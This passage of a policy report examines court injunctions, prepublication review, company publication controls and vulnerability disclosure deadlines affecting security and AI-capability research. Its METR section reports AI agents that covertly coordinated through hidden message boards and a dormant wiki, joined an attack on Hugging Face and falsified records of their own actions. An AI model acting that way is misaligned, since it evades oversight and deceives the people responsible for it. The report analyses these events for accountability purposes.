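The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk." Wrongly ruling against the magazine would do damage to press freedom that a later court could repair, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

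Warren's reasoning is looser than Stewart's test. He used Stewart's words in his findings, but the damage he described was that other countries might get the bomb sooner, and only after years of further work. He accepted doubt about whether the disaster would happen because it would be so large. A government lawyer could make the same argument about almost any finding that might contribute, even remotely, to mass deaths.

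The Federation of American Scientists suggested settling the case out of court, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren was uneasy about the case and offered to appoint five mediators if both sides agreed by two o'clock that afternoon. They did not, and he issued the injunction.

The order limited what the magazine's editor could say about work published elsewhere. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded that June, he described how a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The editor submitted the article to the appeals court as evidence, but the order prevented him from telling his audience whether it was accurate.

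In September other newspapers printed the information, and the government gave up. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, by the count in *The H-Bomb Case*.

Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court ruled on it. Warren's decision is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. A government lawyer can still cite it as a case in which a judge found that technical information from a private author met Stewart's test. The decision is weaker support where no statute like the Atomic Energy Act applies. Warren wrote that he would have granted the injunction without the statute, but he didn't need to decide that.

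### The Boston subway talk

In 2008, three MIT undergraduates, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, faced a much weaker claim. They had found they could rewrite a Boston subway ticket to hold up to $655.36, and they planned to describe this at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on Sunday 10 August. Early that week they met a transit police detective and an FBI agent. According to Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (2008), the detective afterwards told his superiors that both officers were "comfortable and confident" the students would disclose nothing harmful.

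The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued the speakers on a Friday. The next day, the judge on weekend duty ordered them not to provide any information that would materially help someone attack the fare system. The speakers cancelled their talk.

The order did not keep the material secret. Everyone at the convention got a copy of the slides. According to The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008), the MBTA had also attached the slides and the students' confidential report to its public court filings, which contained enough detail to repeat the attack. The MBTA then asked the court to limit the order to information that was not yet public.

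The MBTA also asked for five more months of silence while it repaired the system. On 19 August a different judge, George O'Toole, refused and ended the temporary order. The MBTA had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids the "transmission" of harmful code or information. O'Toole thought this probably meant sending something to a computer, not describing a weakness to an audience. The Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014) notes that he reached this conclusion without relying on the First Amendment. The case is therefore a poor guide to what the Constitution protects.

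The students won in court nine days after they were due to speak. The MBTA dropped its claims against them in October and was working with them on security by December.

### The Volkswagen injunction

An English court delayed a comparable paper for two years. In 2012 Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, a cipher that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer that November, nine months before they planned to publish at a conference in Washington. Volkswagen, which used the chip in millions of cars, learned of the paper only in May 2013. According to Communications of the ACM, Volkswagen could sue in London because Garcia had recently moved to the University of Birmingham. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an injunction lasting until a full trial.

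To explain the flaw, the researchers had to describe the cipher, which its designer, Thales, treated as a trade secret. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a commercial tool for making car keys. Birss thought Volkswagen and Thales could probably prove that the tool's makers had misused the secret and that the researchers should have realised this. English law would then treat publication as a breach of confidence, even though the researchers had never promised Thales to keep the cipher secret.

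The English test for stopping publication before a trial is much easier to pass than Stewart's. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the Human Rights Act requires the claimant to show that it is likely to win at trial. The judge then weighs freedom of expression against other interests. Birss recognised the "high value of academic free speech" but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars." An American judge applying Stewart's test would almost certainly have found that car theft could not damage the nation irreparably.

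The result also depended on how the researchers had obtained the cipher. English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to see how it works. The court heard that a laboratory could have extracted the cipher from the chip itself for about €50,000. If the researchers had paid for that, Volkswagen would have had a much weaker case against the same paper.

Birss said he would have refused an injunction meant only to spare Volkswagen embarrassment, and pointed out that the researchers could still announce that an attack existed. The computer scientist Ed Felten objected in Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) that the paper's main value was its diagnosis of what had gone wrong, which was the part the order removed. The recording industry had threatened to sue Felten in 2001 over a paper on copy protection.

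The University of Birmingham went further than the court required and postponed the paper "in any form" while it took advice, according to ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security*. Verdult spoke at the Washington conference but left out the technical details. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013) included a hash of the forbidden paper so that the researchers could later prove what they had already written. The conference published the paper in August 2015 with an introduction by King and Henderson, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (2015).

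Other European courts might have decided differently. In 2008 the maker of the Mifare Classic, a chip used in London's Oyster card and Boston's CharlieCard, sued to stop researchers from the same group from publishing the chip's flaws. A Dutch judge let them publish, holding that a democratic society needs scientific results to be published and that the researchers had handled the disclosure carefully. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom are both bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so courts can reach opposite results under the same right to free expression.

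Legal risk can stop researchers from publishing before a court is involved. A 2026 study reported in Lawfare found that this risk had led security researchers to abandon projects, withhold findings or avoid whole areas of research. The evidence came from interviews, so it can't show how common this is.

### When a request becomes a threat

An official who expects to lose in court may make a coercive request instead. The "heavy presumption" in the Pentagon Papers opinion is quoted from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, the 1963 case about a state commission's blacklist.

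A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. In its notices, it thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court ruled for the books' publishers.

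In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court endorsed four factors for telling persuasion from coercion, none of them decisive on its own: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

If an NSA official tells a developer that its paper would endanger soldiers and repeatedly asks it to wait, that is persuasion, even if the official is angry. If a Commerce official joins the call and remarks that the developer's export problems could return, a court would probably see a threat. The case is harder if the Commerce official calls a week after an export order and doesn't mention the order. The developer would have good reason to feel threatened but could quote little in court as evidence of a threat.

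The developer could sue over such a threat, and sometimes others whose speech it suppressed could too. In *Bantam Books*, the commission wrote to distributors, and the publishers sued. The National Rifle Association sued over pressure on its insurers. But the plaintiff must be able to trace the harm to the official.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts, mostly about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts with officials. The plaintiffs also failed to show that officials were likely to cause further removals of their posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials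 had coerced anyone.

*Murthy* would make it hard for outsiders to challenge a quiet agreement like the one the NSA reportedly sought from OpenAI and Anthropic. A cryptographer who wanted to read an unpublished paper would have to show that the company would otherwise have published it. The company could reply that it was worried about the danger anyway, as OpenAI's research chief reportedly was. An employee whose own paper the company blocked after an official's call would have a clearer injury but would still have to prove that the call was the reason. The developer has the best claim but the least incentive to sue, because it has to keep dealing with the same officials.

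If a developer publishes against an official's wishes and then loses a contract or licence, it can sue for retaliation. It has to show that its speech was a reason for the punishment, and officials can argue that they would have done the same anyway. Legion's suit over the export order of June 2026 ended without a ruling on this point. A developer's legal protection would be less certain if it refused to stop an experiment than if it refused to withhold a paper, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects research itself.

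### A suit to stop a preprint

Suppose two university researchers use a publicly available AI model to find a weakness in a cipher that most websites use. Their attack recovers a website's private key in a weekend on rented computers. They have no security clearance or government contract. They plan to post their findings on Monday as a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. They send a draft to the NSA as a courtesy, and the government sues on Friday to stop publication.

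The government would first struggle to find a law that forbids the paper. The secrecy and export laws probably don't, and Volkswagen's argument fails because the cipher is a public standard with no trade secret to protect. Government lawyers would have to argue that a court can act without a statute when the danger is great enough. Warren accepted that argument in 1979, but several justices in the Pentagon Papers case thought it important that Congress had not authorised an injunction.

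The government could still get a temporary order over a weekend. A judge who has two days to read a technical paper, and a sworn statement from the NSA that banks are at risk, may well block publication until a hearing. Justice Brennan warned against such temporary orders in the Pentagon Papers case, but his concurrence does not bind other judges.

At the hearing, the government would need evidence that the attack works at the key lengths people actually use. Its request would fail for an attack like the one in Anthropic's lattice papers, since nobody could carry it out. If the attack were practical, officials could say that criminals would use it within days, long before most websites could change their encryption. They could also make a good case that some of the damage would be irreparable, because replacing a stolen key doesn't restore the secrecy of old messages that someone has intercepted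 and can now read.

The researchers would answer that the harm is not direct, because criminals would have to choose to commit it. They could add that silence would not reliably prevent the harm, because other people have the same AI model and may find the same weakness. They would also have a better reason than *The Progressive* had for publishing the technical details, because other cryptographers need the method to check the claim and to find out whether related ciphers have the same flaw.

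Leaving out the working code would help the researchers in court. The MIT students similarly argued in their brief that they had always planned to withhold key details, so there was no imminent harm for a judge to prevent. The government might respond by asking only for cuts to the method, as it did in 1979, and for a delay of a few weeks rather than a permanent ban. A short delay with a fixed end date would be easier for a judge to accept, although it would still be a prior restraint.

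On these facts, the government could plausibly win an order briefly stopping publication, but would probably lose a request for an indefinite one. The outcome is uncertain because no American appeals court has decided a similar case.

The government's position is weaker once copies are circulating. If the researchers have sent the draft to five colleagues, a judge can order them to stop sharing it, and the order can also bind anyone who helps them after learning of it. A colleague abroad who acts independently is much harder for the court to reach. If the paper has been on a public website for a day and strangers have copied it, an injunction against the researchers protects very little.

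Officials might still seek an order after a finding has become public. In the *Progressive* case, they argued that a judge should consider how much additional harm a new publication would do, even if parts of the information were already public. An appeals court was also willing to stop Defense Distributed from reposting its gun files while copies were still online. A judge might therefore forbid the researchers to publish a clearer version or add working code, even while everyone else discusses the original.

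American courts can usually punish researchers for disobeying an injunction, even if it seems pointless or a higher court later finds that the judge should never have issued it. The students' brief cited a 1986 appeals decision that excused a newspaper for defying an invalid prior restraint, but the exception is narrow. An emergency appeal is safer, but the researchers would have to stay silent about the paper during the appeal, even though other people can already read it online.

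## Contracts and company review

American courts rarely stop people from publishing unless they have agreed to seek permission first, but courts readily enforce those agreements. Most people who learn of a finding about dangerous AI capabilities before the public does have made such an agreement with a government agency, an employer, or the developer that gave them access.

### Promises to the government

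When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, either during his employment or afterwards. He later published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without first showing it to the agency. The government sued, and conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

Snepp lost anyway, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The majority held that he had broken his trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained, because the CIA might recognise a harmful detail that a former officer would miss. An injunction already required him to submit future writing. The justices added a constructive trust, which treated his earnings, about $60,000 by the time of the suit, as the government's property. The constructive trust spared the government from having to prove harm,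 which might have meant revealing more secrets in court. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute, contract term or established rule supported this remedy.

An author who does submit a manuscript keeps some protection. If the two sides can't agree on cuts, the majority wrote, the CIA has to ask a court for an injunction. But many authors accept cuts long before a dispute reaches court, as five former employees of security agencies explained when they challenged the review system in 2019. One of them, Timothy Edgar, accepted some cuts he objected to in his book on surveillance because he didn't want to delay publication or harm his relationship with the reviewers. Richard Immerman appealed and got back about 80 percent of what the agencies had removed from his history of the CIA. Melvin Goodman waited eleven months for the CIA to review a book, although its general target is 30 days.

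The judges dismissed the case at an early stage, so no court tested these accounts. Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the review was a reasonable way to protect secrets. He compared it to a funnel that takes in a wide range of writing and removes only the sensitive parts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. Under the standard nondisclosure forms, the duty applies during employment "and at all times thereafter." Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* calls the system a "mammoth" prior restraint on millions of people.

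Suppose a mathematician leaves the NSA for an AI developer and uses its model to find a weakness in a cipher. NSA policy requires former employees to submit a text for review if they are unsure whether everything in it is unclassified and approved for release. The mathematician may be unable to rule out that an idea came from the old job, so the paper goes to the NSA, which aims to answer within 25 days. A co-author who never worked for the government has no such duty but must wait too. If they published without the review, the government would gain little from a constructive trust on the earnings, since a preprint earns nothing. A court could still order the mathematician to submit future papers.

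### Clauses in contracts and grants

Contracts can impose a similar duty on people who have never had access to secret information. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Pentagon's contracting rules, forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract or a related program without written approval. It exempts information that is already public and research that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental. *Objectionable Clauses*, a guide from the University of Texas at San Antonio, notes that projects involving protected defence information can't use the research exemption.

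According to the text on FindLaw, the contractor must ask at least ten business days before the planned release and include the same condition in its subcontracts. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer.

Universities have often objected to such terms. COGR, an association of research universities, examined 138 awards with restrictive language and found proposed limits on publication in 105, including this clause in 47. The limits reached universities through ordinary paperwork. COGR collected troublesome cases, so its figures don't show how common the limits are among all awards.

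A developer that tests a model's hacking ability under a defence contract could need permission to publish an unclassified result. If it accepts that condition, it could also lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research.

The terms between developers and CAISI are harder to assess. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for joint research and access to models. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These announcements describe access, but not who can publish the results or block their publication.

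NIST often works with companies through cooperative research and development agreements. Federal law bars agencies from disclosing trade secrets they receive under such an agreement, and lets them keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. If a testing agreement takes this form, the government may have a legal reason to withhold a finding even when no security official has objected to its release.

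### Review inside the companies

Researchers at AI developers usually need their employer's permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made permission harder to get. "Strategic" papers on generative AI reportedly had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that the papers were worth publishing.

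One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad next to competitors. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication. DeepMind officially replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

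In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI that September, wrote in a parting message that his team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was the one putting AI into the world. A spokesman defended the team's work as rigorous and said that OpenAI had widened its scope.

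Most of this evidence is anonymous, and the disputed papers were mainly commercially or politically awkward rather than dangerous. But the same reviewers would handle a paper with dangerous findings. If an official asks a company to hold a paper, its managers can use an existing embargo without telling the authors or the public the reason for the delay. OpenAI relied on the same authority over staff in November when it told them to avoid code-breaking mathematics, although that instruction stopped research rather than publication.

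Employees who leave may still have obligations. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise, but not from their ordinary duties to protect confidential information.

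### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outside evaluators also have to accept a developer's conditions to get access to the company. The best-documented example is an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

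OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, but it did not use this power to hide the main findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were copies of the models and should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI mostly removed detail. METR's private report had contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also cut some context on how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the report, METR stated that apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on that, but METR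 had seen the removed text.

The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the cuts did. The investigators could answer only seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or the full extent of the security breach. They also had to leave out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

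The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the access that METR had recently said such an investigation needs. METR got about half of that access at OpenAI.

| Recommended access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a bit over 90 percent of the agents' message-board activity |
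| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searching the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

METR received most of the transcripts late. OpenAI first provided about 80 and then 200 more. When METR asked for a broader set on 3 August, OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time. On 7 August METR submitted a draft warning that its transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI recalculated the share as roughly 30 percent and invited the investigators back to see nearly everything. The prospect of the warning appearing in the published report may have encouraged OpenAI to find the data.

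The investigators learned on their third visit that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, so a report published earlier would have left out one of the most alarming findings. METR published on 26 August, 25 days after its first draft, and the final exchange of edits and cuts took only five of those days.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so METR needed AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

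OpenAI also gave feedback on emphasis and tone. A reviewer can influence a text without removing anything if the author will need the reviewer's goodwill again. METR stood by its substantive claims, but wrote in a footnote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Edgar had accepted cuts to his book for much the same reason.

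OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything. A commenter on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. METR investigated by invitation and did not have the board's legal powers to get evidence.

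### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who isn't invited can test a model through an ordinary account, but has to accept the terms of service. These usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which a safety test may require. The company can close the account and, in principle, sue. Even a small risk of either may deter a graduate student whose thesis depends on the account.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, applicants would be vetted, and companies could delegate this to universities or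 other trusted bodies. Suspended users could also appeal, so a company would not be the only judge of who may test its models.

Both protections would mainly help outsiders make findings that a company doesn't control, so a government that persuaded the company to stay silent would have to persuade the outsiders too. Neither protection would force the company to reveal anything.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts part of this idea. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. A signatory can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days, but it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase a serious risk. That exception could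 cover many findings about dangerous capabilities, but the company has to justify the extra time instead of just withholding consent.

### What the law lets a developer withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new frontier models. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, a developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. If an official persuaded a developer to leave out a finding for national security reasons, the published document would therefore often show that something had been removed. But the duty applies only to documents the law requires, so a company does not have to disclose that it chose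 not to write some other paper.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows similar redactions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. California exempts these incident reports from its public records law. Signatories to the EU code send their full safety frameworks and model reports confidentially to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with serious risks. The summaries leave out sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards. Under each of these systems, a regulator can learn of a danger without the public being told.

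SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

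These protections don't cover telling a newspaper. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the July attack, that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Under SB 53, an employee could take such a concern to the attorney general if the danger seemed grave enough. The law would not protect an employee who gave the emails to a reporter, even though a newspaper may be the only recipient likely to make the warning public.

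### The German wiki

On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

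OpenAI had signed the EU code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office and up to fifteen to report other serious harm. As Constantin points out, thousands of posts on an abandoned website don't clearly fit either category. SB 53 probably didn't require a report either, because it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

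The incident was still worth knowing about, because the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had also coordinated by leaving messages where nobody expected them. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its systems. It promised to publish a framework in the coming weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide.

A voluntary framework would let OpenAI decide which incidents count and how long it can wait. The company could make its deadlines enforceable by including them in the safety framework it has to publish under SB 53. The California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

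## Timed disclosure of software flaws

The framework that OpenAI promised after the wiki incident would cover unexpected behaviour by its own models. For flaws in other people's software, the industry already practises coordinated disclosure, in which a finding stays secret for a while but everyone involved knows from the start when the secrecy should end.

### From report to publication

The finder first writes to the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for the software) and explains how to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and starts work on a repair. By then the countdown to public disclosure has usually begun. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that CERT/CC, which helps when a finder and a vendor can't manage alone, starts counting from its first attempt to contact the vendor. A vendor therefore gains no extra time by ignoring the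 message. Once there is a patch, the vendor or finder publishes an advisory, often with a number from CVE, a public catalogue of flaws. Users still have to install the patch, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

CERT/CC publishes reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an earlier or later date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing an established standard. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, currently allows 90 days before publication. If attackers are already using a flaw, the period drops to seven days, since further silence would mainly keep the victims uninformed.

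Until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team gave users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. On 13 November the team dropped the extra 30 days, and it now publishes on day 90 whether or not the vendor has released a patch.

The table shows how the two rules differ by applying them to a real case, with invented dates for Apple's patch. Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS Frameworks to Apple on 30 October 2026, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a deadline of 28 January 2027. Since July 2025, the team has posted such entries about a week after each report (Willis, 2025). Each entry gives the vendor, the product and the dates, but does not describe the flaw.

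| Apple releases a patch | Details under the old rule | Details under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December (day 47) | 15 January | 28 January |
| 21 January (day 83) | 20 February | 28 January |
| 8 February (day 101), with an extension | 27 February | 28 January, before the patch |
| Never | 28 January | 28 January |

Vendors argue hardest for an extension when they expect to miss the deadline by a few days. In January 2015 Microsoft asked Google to wait two days for a scheduled Windows update, and Google published anyway. The next month Google introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch due soon, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Google's Project Zero has now abolished the grace period. It finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable, according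 to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Vendors may still get more time to fix hardware flaws.

The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Vendors had warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, force vendors to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and lead some to stop trying. The team kept the shorter deadlines but phased them in.

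### Cisco and Michael Lynn

In 2005 Cisco used the courts to silence Michael Lynn, a researcher at the security firm ISS. Lynn had worked out how an attacker could run programs on Cisco's routers, which carry much of the internet's traffic. In April Cisco had fixed the particular flaw he used, but many customers had not installed the update, and few knew that such an attack was possible. Lynn planned to explain the attack in July at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. By his account, Cisco wanted to delay the talk for about a year, until it had a new version of the router software. ISS agreed to withdraw the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference book.

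Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. Cisco and ISS went to court, and the next day he accepted a permanent injunction against spreading the material further. Copies of the slides were soon online.

The usual reason for delay is to give the vendor time to write a patch, but Cisco already had one. It had a better argument that customers needed more time to install the patch, but customers had little reason to hurry while they didn't know how serious the problem was. Unlike Cisco, the MBTA and Volkswagen still had flaws to repair when they later went to court over similar research.

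### How Anthropic handled the Mythos flaws

Anthropic had to apply these customs to thousands of flaws at once. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks for many of them. It withheld the model from the public but gave about 50 organisations early access through Project Glasswing, which let them search their own software before criminals had a comparable model. The organisations included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

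Besides delaying a product, Anthropic withheld findings, because Mythos had discovered flaws in other people's software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they described only a few of the potential flaws in detail because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. They explained what an attacker could do with one unpatched flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but did not name the program.

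Before telling maintainers, Anthropic normally sends a finding to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce it and write a report if it is real. Anthropic published these totals for all its Claude models, not just Mythos, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
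| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

More than 3,200 of the reported findings went straight to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched in June. By November, the patched share had doubled from about 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled to nearly 4,500.

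Glasswing's partners reported far more, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and no public record exists to check it against. The partners had asked for confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew quoted a spokeswoman as saying that Anthropic later relaxed them so that important findings could circulate more widely.

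### Deadlines and hashes

For flaws it reports before the end of 2026, Anthropic allows 90 days before it publishes, and it normally waits another 45 days after a patch to publish full technical details. From 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, and the wait after a patch will be 30 days. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator, and Anthropic will publish when the period ends.

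Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense if the aim is to limit the damage when attackers do find one. But Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also commits the company to generally defer to a maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a flaw lower.

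Anthropic has not always met its disclosure deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed after more than 90 days. In November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic's policy also lets it depart from the normal schedule for "a compelling security-related reason", which could include a request from an official.

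Even a loose deadline lets outsiders check whether a flaw was disclosed on time. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline by default. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that complex flaws may take longer to resolve and that the company wants to be friendly to developers. OpenAI could therefore agree to an official's request to delay disclosure by another six months without missing any published date.

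Anthropic also publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. It puts the project's name, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and other details into a document, then runs it through SHA-3-512, a function that turns any text into a short string, the hash. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the published hash, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains.

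At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If a text matches the hash, that proves Anthropic had that exact text when it posted the hash. The date is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own records and, as Anthropic notes on the dashboard, can be earlier than the posting.

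The hashes can't show that the list is complete. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, while the models had produced nearly 38,000 candidates, most of which no outside firm had reviewed. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because the flaw was already known. The hash stays on the page with a line through it, but readers don't learn what it covered or why Anthropic withdrew it. If Anthropic withdrew a real flaw at an agency's request, the entry would look like any other withdrawn entry. No one has reported this happening.

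### More reports than maintainers can handle

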